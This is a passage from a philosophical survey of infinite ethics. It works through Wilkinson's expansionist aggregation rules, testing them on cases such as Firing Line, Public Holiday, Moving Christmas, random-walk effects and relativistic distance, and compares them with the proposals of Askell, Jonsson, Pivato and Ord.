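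Now rearrange the line before anyone dies. The people from places 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on, who survive only in F, move to places 15, 35, 55 and so on. The people from 5, 25, 45 and so on take the places they left. The people from 15, 35, 55 and so on move to 5, 25, 45 and so on. Everyone else stays put. Each of these groups is infinite, so there is exactly one person for every place. Let S* be the world where every second person in the new line dies, and F* the world where every fifth does:

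| Original places | S | F | S* | F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 25, 45, … | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15, 35, 55, … | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30, … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The people from 15, 35, 55 and so on survive in S* and die in F, and everyone else fares the same in both. So S* is better than F by Pareto over persons. The same people survive in S and die in F*, and everyone else again fares the same, so S is better than F*.

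Suppose that F is at least as good as S. S* and F* have the same patterns of death along the line as S and F, so F* is at least as good as S*. But then

F ≽ S ≻ F* ≽ S* ≻ F,

where ≽ means "at least as good as" and ≻ means "better than". F would have to be better than itself. Suppose instead that S is at least as good as F. A similar rearrangement, which this time splits the people who survive only in F into two infinite groups, produces a cycle in the other direction. So neither world is at least as good as the other.

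This argument doesn't depend on the proportions, so it works equally well if the choice is between killing every second person and killing every ninety-ninth. But Pareto over persons would settle a choice between killing every second person and killing every fourth, because everyone who dies in the latter case also dies in the former. A theory built on Pareto over persons can therefore rank killing half the line as worse than killing a quarter of it, but not as worse than killing about one percent.

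The argument also rules out a natural compromise. Cain suggested that utilitarians could compare options by each person's welfare where that favours one option, and otherwise use something like Vallentyne's rule. His example was a version of the sphere with mortal people, where either option leaves infinitely many lives good and infinitely many bad, and where it seems preferable to confine the suffering to the sphere. In Firing Line, such a compromise, with SBI3 over positions as the second step, produces the same cycle. Individual welfare favours S over F* and S* over F, but it does not settle F against S or F* against S*, so SBI3 applies and ranks F above S and F* above S*. Wilkinson thinks that it is safe to follow Pareto over persons when only finitely many people have different positions in the two worlds, and that caution is needed otherwise.

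The argument loosely follows the work of Askell, who accepts its conclusion. Askell holds that most infinite worlds are incomparable and that this creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible, but that giving up any of the premises would be worse. Wilkinson treats the result as a refutation of Pareto over persons. Any act that benefits one infinite set of future people instead of another resembles Firing Line, so a theory with this principle is not minimally complete if agents ever face such choices. Whether they do depends on how far the effects of their acts reach.

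Wilkinson also relies on the judgement that F is plainly better than S, but that judgement is less secure than it looks. Suppose the people in places 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on swap with those in places 5, 15, 25 and so on. The people who die in S now occupy every fifth place, and those who die in F occupy every second. SBI3 applied to positions reverses its verdict, although the same people live and die as before. Anyone who thinks that the badness of these deaths cannot depend on the order of the queue therefore has a reason to accept incomparability, since rejecting it means accepting that the order matters.

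Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, tries to avoid both sets of problems by taking "people at times" as the locations. Each location is the person born at a given time, whoever that is, so two different people born at the same time in different futures count as counterparts. Each location includes a whole life's welfare, so Cain's objection doesn't apply. Births also come in an order, so order-sensitive rules can be used. Conserving a resource, with welfare (2, 2, 2, 2, …), then ranks above depleting it, with (3, 3, 1, 1, …), even if the two policies lead to entirely different people. The conflict returns when the same people could be born in a different order. Given a freezer of infinitely many embryos and a fixed series of good and bad periods, thawing the embryos in a different order can make one person better off and nobody worse off. Jonsson is willing to say that this is no improvement,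 which is close to Wilkinson's position on the Shuffle.

### Is a ranking by position impartial?

SBI3 considers where people are, but it gives every place the same weight and requires expansions from every starting region to agree, so it does not discount by location. It is also compatible with Finite Anonymity. If two places swap values, every region that includes both has the same total as before, so neither world can be ranked above the other. The same holds if finitely many people change places and take their welfare with them.

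The harder cases involve infinitely many beneficiaries. On Wilkinson's account of impartiality, one can favour F in Firing Line only if the group that survives in F but not in S is larger than the group that survives in S but not in F. The two groups have the same cardinality, and neither contains the other. The first group counts as larger, as Wilkinson needs, only if we measure size by density, since it fills four places in ten and the second fills one.

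Density is a stable measure for places, whose positions are essential to them, but it is much less natural for people. In the Shuffle, the odd-numbered dancers fill half the places in one dance and a quarter in the other, so the same group of people has a different density in each dance. Wilkinson concedes that this is "a little strange" and applies the measure to positions instead. Applying it to positions answers the charge that expansionism favours some places over others, but it doesn't show that the rule is impartial between people unless one already accepts that we should count places.

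Nebel challenges the assumption, shared by both sides, that outcomes can be ranked impartially. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) starts from the tradition of the economist John Harsanyi, in which the value of an outcome depends on how good it is for each individual. Nebel argues that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. On this approach, value is fundamentally agent-relative, meaning that morality does not give everyone the same ranking of outcomes to promote. If Nebel is right, a theory that starts from people cannot offer the impartial ranking that Askell and Wilkinson both seek.

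## Expanded addition and its test cases

SBI3 works with any natural structure, but not every structure is useful. If we arranged people by height and started with everyone between 169 and 171 centimetres, the first region would already have an infinite or undefined total, because in an infinite universe infinitely many people fall within that range. Wilkinson therefore builds regions from positions in space and time. A bounded stretch of spacetime can hold only finitely many brains, and so only a finite amount of pleasure.

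The first version of the rule is SE1 ("SE" stands for "spatiotemporal expansionism"). Let D(r) be the cumulative difference between two worlds W and W′ inside a ball of radius r around a starting point P in spacetime. W is better than W′ if, for every P, there is some radius beyond which D(r) is always positive. The worlds are equally good if, for every P, there is some radius beyond which D(r) is always 0.

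SE1 differs from SBI3 in several other ways. It expands from single points, whereas SBI3 expands from bounded regions of every shape, so fewer starting places have to agree and SE1 can rank more worlds. It uses ordinary geometric distance with time as a fourth dimension: d² = Δx² + Δt², where Δx is the separation in space and Δt the separation in time. SE1 also has a condition for two worlds being equally good, which SBI3 lacks. Finally, Wilkinson explicitly assumes what Lauwers and Vallentyne call Zero Independence, so we can again subtract one world from the other and compare the result with the zero world.

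### Public Holiday and the area rule

In Public Holiday, the queen of a kingdom that will last forever is founding a yearly festival. She can choose between two dates half a year apart. Each festival is worth 1, except that the first is worth 1.01 if she chooses the later date.

Here D(r) is the value of the world with the later date minus that of the world with the earlier date, within a region that expands from the first of the earlier dates. D(r) drops to −1, rises to 0.01 half a year later, and then alternates forever between −0.99 at the start of each new year and 0.01 half a year later. Neither world stays ahead, so SE1 does not rank them. Yet the world with the earlier date leads by at least 0.99 for half of each year, while the other leads by only 0.01 for the other half.

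Wilkinson's second rule, SE2, takes the size of the lead into account by measuring the area under the graph of D(r). Let

A(R) = ∫₀ᴿ D(r) dr,

so that stretches where D(r) is negative count as negative area. W is better than W′ if A(R) goes to plus infinity from every starting point P. The worlds are equally good if, from every P, A(R) stays between two fixed bounds. Wilkinson's wording asks the area to diverge "unconditionally", which would normally mean in whatever order one adds the pieces. That reading would make SE2 silent in Public Holiday, where the positive slivers alone add up to infinity and so do the negative ones. The pieces have to go in order of distance.

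Let the delay be a fraction f of a year and the bonus b. After the first year, D(r) is b − 1 for a fraction f of each year and b for the rest. The area added per year is

f(b − 1) + (1 − f)b = b − f.

With f = 0.5 and b = 0.01, this is −0.49 a year. The area goes to minus infinity, and other starting points change only the early part of the sum. SE2 therefore ranks the earlier date higher, as Wilkinson claims. By the same formula, a bonus of 0.01 would justify a delay of three days but not four.

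Postponing an endless series of festivals makes the world worse, which may seem odd. Wilkinson replies that a full year's delay would simply remove one festival and add 0.01 to another, so a shorter delay should be a smaller loss. Leaving out the 0.01 bonus allows a firmer argument. Two half-year delays add up to a full-year delay, which is worse by Pareto over positions because one festival disappears and every later date is unchanged. If each half-year delay left the world at least as good as before, then by transitivity the full-year delay would too.

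### Moving Christmas

In Wilkinson's example, the Consistent family celebrates Christmas at the family home every year, through endless generations. One generation can move to a new address, where all later Christmases would take place at the same times and bring the same joy. Compared with staying, moving changes the value by −1 a year at the old address and +1 a year at the new one. Intuitively the two worlds are equally good, but SE1 does not rank them, even if the family moves only a millimetre.

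Wilkinson holds that SE2 makes the worlds equally good, because the stretches during which one of them leads get shorter fast enough for their total length to be finite. They do not. Let the new address be a distance d from the old one, and start at the old address one year before the first affected Christmas. The nth Christmas is at distance n if the family stays and √(n² + d²) if it moves. Between those two radii D(r) is −1, so the nth Christmas contributes an area of

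−(√(n² + d²) − n), or about −d²/2n when n is large.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite limit, and neither does this one. From the new address the signs are reversed, and from a point midway between the two addresses the Christmases cancel exactly. For d = 1:

| Christmases counted | Area from the old address | Area from the new address | Area from midway | Area per year from the old address |
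|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.36 | +1.36 | 0 | −0.136 |
| 100 | −2.48 | +2.48 | 0 | −0.025 |
| 1,000 | −3.63 | +3.63 | 0 | −0.004 |

The area goes to minus infinity from one address and to plus infinity from the other, so SE2 gives no ranking. The divergence is extremely slow for realistic moves. If one year counts as much as one light-year and the family moves ten kilometres, the area passes 1 only after a number of years with nearly 10²⁴ digits. But SE2 depends on the limit, so the slow divergence doesn't change the result.

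The choice of distance measure matters in Christmas, although Wilkinson suggests that other measures would give the same verdicts, such as those with dᵖ = |Δx|ᵖ + |Δt|ᵖ for another positive p. The nth gap is then about dᵖ/(p·nᵖ⁻¹), and these gaps have a finite sum only if p is greater than 2. Ordinary distance, with p = 2, is the borderline case. A larger p would restore the tie, but the regions would no longer be round, and Wilkinson chose geometric distance because it treats all directions alike.

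A simpler fix is to divide the area by the radius, which gives the average of D(r) up to that radius. On this rule, W is better if, from every starting point, the average eventually stays above some fixed positive number, and the worlds are equally good if it tends to 0 from every starting point. The worlds in Christmas are then equally good, as the last column of the table suggests. In Public Holiday the average tends to −0.49, so the earlier date is still better.

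Averaging also removes a less obvious fault in SE1. Compare the zero world with (1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8, …), where the values arise a year apart. D(r) is 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on. Since it is always positive, SE1 ranks this world above the zero world. But the area is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, so SE2 ranks the two as equally good. The rules therefore contradict each other, although Wilkinson states that SE2 implies SE1 and so keeps all of its verdicts. SE2's verdict is better, since the gains and losses cancel exactly. SE1 goes wrong because it omits Vallentyne and Kagan's fixed margin k. If the lead had to be at least k, the area would be infinite and the two rules would agree.

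SE2 also has trouble with such ties. If the values stay the same but the losses arise in years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, D(r) is 1/2 for two years, 1/4 for four years, 1/8 for eight years, and so on. Each of these periods adds 1 to the area, so the area is infinite and SE2 ranks this world above the zero world, even though only the dates have changed and the values still add up to 0 in any order. The averaged rule treats both versions as ties, because D(r) and its average both shrink to 0.

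### Random effects that never end

Wilkinson's hardest case is Writing or Netflix. Rita can spend the next hour finishing a paper on ethics or watching television. If she finishes the paper, a policymaker will read it and increase funding for an aid programme, which will save k people from painful deaths. Her choice will also have random effects that continue forever.

Ordinary acts plausibly have such effects. Someone who helps an elderly person across a road delays several drivers, and those drivers delay others. If one of them conceives a child that evening, arriving home slightly later means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who alters the timing of other conceptions. Even the position of one's body significantly changes the positions of the planets over more than 500 million years, through its tiny gravitational pull.

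In the simplified model, finishing the paper produces a benefit of k, followed by one random difference a year. These differences are independent and follow the same probability distribution, in which a positive difference of any size is as likely as a negative one of the same size. Wilkinson compares the outcomes that would actually occur, and uses probability only to describe what they are typically like.

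Suppose k is a whole number and each difference is +1 or −1, as if decided by a fair coin. Then D(r) is a random walk that starts at k. However large k is, with probability 1 the walk returns to 0 infinitely often and takes both positive and negative values. SE1 is therefore practically certain not to rank the two worlds.

Wilkinson argues that SE2 avoids this result. For any two fixed bounds, the probability that the area lies between them approaches 0 as the radius grows. Wilkinson infers from this that the area is guaranteed to diverge to plus or minus infinity, each with probability 1/2, and that one of Rita's outcomes must therefore be better.

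The random walk itself is a counterexample to this inference. The probability that a fair-coin walk is back at its starting point is about 8 percent after 100 steps and 0.8 percent after 10,000. The probability that it lies within any fixed bounds also tends to 0. Yet the walk keeps coming back, which is why SE1 yields no verdict. A low probability of being near 0 at each late time is compatible with infinitely many visits to 0. For the area to diverge to plus infinity, it must eventually rise above any given level and never fall below it again.

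The area under the walk doesn't do this. *Persistence probabilities & exponents* describes a method due to the mathematician Yakov Sinai that shows why.

Between successive visits to 0, the walk makes an excursion above or below 0, and each excursion is as likely as its mirror image. The area measured at those visits is therefore also a symmetric random walk, as *Persistence probabilities & exponents* (2012) notes, and it keeps swinging between ever larger positive and negative values. The benefit k makes no difference in the long run, because the walk that starts at k eventually reaches 0, and the same argument applies from then on.

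A more general argument covers any random differences with finite variance. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, an event has probability 0 or 1 if reordering finitely many of the independent draws cannot affect whether it happens. Reordering the first m differences shifts the later area by a fixed amount, which cannot affect whether the area diverges to plus infinity, so this divergence has probability 0 or 1. If it had probability 1, the chance of a positive area would approach 1 over time, but that chance approaches 1/2. After n coin tosses, for example, the benefit has added kn to the area, while the random part typically has a size of about √(n³/3). For k = 100, the chance that the area is positive is about 96 percent after 10,000 steps, 57 percent after a million and 50.7 percent after 100 million. Divergence to plus infinity therefore has probability 0, as does divergence to minus infinity,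 so SE2 gives no ranking with probability 1.

A simulation could easily suggest otherwise, because the swings are slow. In *Persistence of iterated partial sums*, Dembo, Ding and Gao (2012) proved that for walks that start at 0 and whose steps have mean zero and finite variance, the chance that the area stays negative throughout the first n steps shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). Making that chance ten times smaller therefore takes ten thousand times as many steps.

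Averaging doesn't help here. After n steps, the random part of the average lead is typically about √(n/3), or 577 after a million steps, and it also swings further and further in both directions.

Wilkinson concedes that even if SE2 worked as intended, Rita could not know which outcome was better. She would be equally ignorant in a finite world, a problem the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses as "cluelessness". SE2's failure is a more serious problem because, unless some stronger rule supplies one, there is no fact for her to know about which outcome is better. She may still have a reason to write, because if each later location has the same chances under both options, Tarsney and Wilkinson's method of comparing probabilities counts only the k lives. Wilkinson returns to comparing actual outcomes in *Chaos, add infinitum*, which argues that a solution is possible but has "some peculiar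 implications about how aggregation works".

### Whose distance?

According to special relativity, observers moving at different velocities disagree about lengths, durations and which events are simultaneous, and no experiment shows that one of them is truly at rest. The distance between two events, which the discussion so far has taken as fixed, therefore depends on the observer. Wilkinson shows in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that this undermines both SE1 and SE2.

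In the example, happy people are born at regular intervals forever on a planet called Erid. If you visit, your spacecraft will slightly disturb the planet's star and set the whole system moving, without making anyone's life better or worse. Suppose there is one birth a year by the planet's own clocks, and that the disturbed planet moves at four-fifths of the speed of light, the speed Wilkinson uses for illustration. Measure time in years and distance in light-years, and count births from the point where the planet's two possible paths separate. In the coordinates of the undisturbed planet, a ball of radius 1,000 contains 1,000 births if you pass by but only 468 if you visit, because the moving planet's births are further apart in both space and time. In the coordinates of the moving planet, the numbers are reversed. In each set of coordinates, the planet at rest has more births, and its lead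 grows forever as the ball expands. The same conflict arises at any speed above zero.

Wilkinson replaces geometric distance with the spacetime interval, s² = Δx² − Δt², on which all observers agree. For events that one planet or person could be present at in turn, the interval gives the time that would pass on their own clock. Wilkinson rejects two alternatives. If the ranking depended on the velocity of the person making the judgement, an agent could make an outcome better by speeding up. If the rule instead required the rankings at all velocities to agree, it would yield no ranking for Erid.

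The region within a fixed interval of a point stretches endlessly along the paths of light rays, so it can contain infinite value. Wilkinson addresses this by starting from points in the agent's past. Two available outcomes can differ only in the part of spacetime that the agent can still affect, and each region overlaps that part in a finite volume. The new rule, RSE, also relaxes the requirement that all starting points agree. One world is better if it stays ahead from at least one starting point that gives finite sums and the other stays ahead from none. Wilkinson acknowledges that RSE in this simple form can be intransitive, and suggests modifying it along the lines of SE2.

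According to Wilkinson, RSE ranks the two futures of Erid as equally good. From the point where the paths separate, it does: the nth birth is n years away by the planet's own clock on either path, so the births cancel. But other starting points give different results. Place the separation at position 0 and time 0. The nth birth is then at position 0 and time n if you pass by, and at position 4n/3 and time 5n/3 if you visit. Now start at position 0 and time −3. The squared intervals, ignoring sign, are

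(n + 3)² = n² + 6n + 9 if you pass by, and
(5n/3 + 3)² − (4n/3)² = n² + 10n + 9 if you visit.

The undisturbed births always come first, and their lead eventually stays between 1 and 2. If we start at position −4 and time −5 instead, the two expressions swap and the moving planet leads by the same amount. Both starting points are in the agent's past, and they give opposite rankings, so RSE yields no ranking. Measuring areas or averages does not remove the conflict, because each lead lasts forever.

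General relativity adds a further complication because matter curves spacetime. Wilkinson proposes using the corresponding distance measure for curved spacetime and conjectures that RSE would work in almost all realistic cases.

### Averages and infinite numbers

In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, the economist Marcus Pivato ranks worlds by the limit of the average welfare of people inside a ball around a central point as the ball's radius grows. In Firing Line the limits are 0.8 and 0.5, so killing every fifth person ranks above killing every second. To deal with relativity, Pivato counts a person as inside once their life fits within the ball according to at least one of a widening set of reference frames.

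This average can also compare the outcomes in Writing or Netflix. In Wilkinson's simplified model, the random differences average out to 0 with probability 1, so Rita's two outcomes are equally good. But the k lives also average out to 0, however large k is, as the four extra survivors did in the rescue case. Ord compares averaging to putting a dark filter over a camera lens, which makes very bright scenes visible but hides detail in the shadows.

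Ord's hyperreal numbers preserve both kinds of detail. If value has a constant density ρ throughout space, summing over expanding spheres gives a total of (4/3)πρω³, where ω is an infinite number, and an extra benefit of 7 anywhere raises the total by exactly 7. But the method adds nothing to the overtaking criterion's rankings of worlds unless one picks a particular ultrafilter. The sign of the total in Rita's case depends on that choice, as does the sign of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ….

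Ord also acknowledges that the method needs a privileged point in space to expand from, and that it samples the running total only at a sequence of separate radii. Both features affect the result in the Christmas case. If d = 1 and the expansion starts at the old address, a year before the first affected Christmas, then at every whole-number radius the ball has just reached a Christmas at the old address but not the matching one at the new address, so moving has a value of −1. If the expansion starts half a year earlier, then at every whole-number radius from 2 onwards the ball has reached both the latest Christmas at the old address and the matching one at the new address, so moving has a value of 0.
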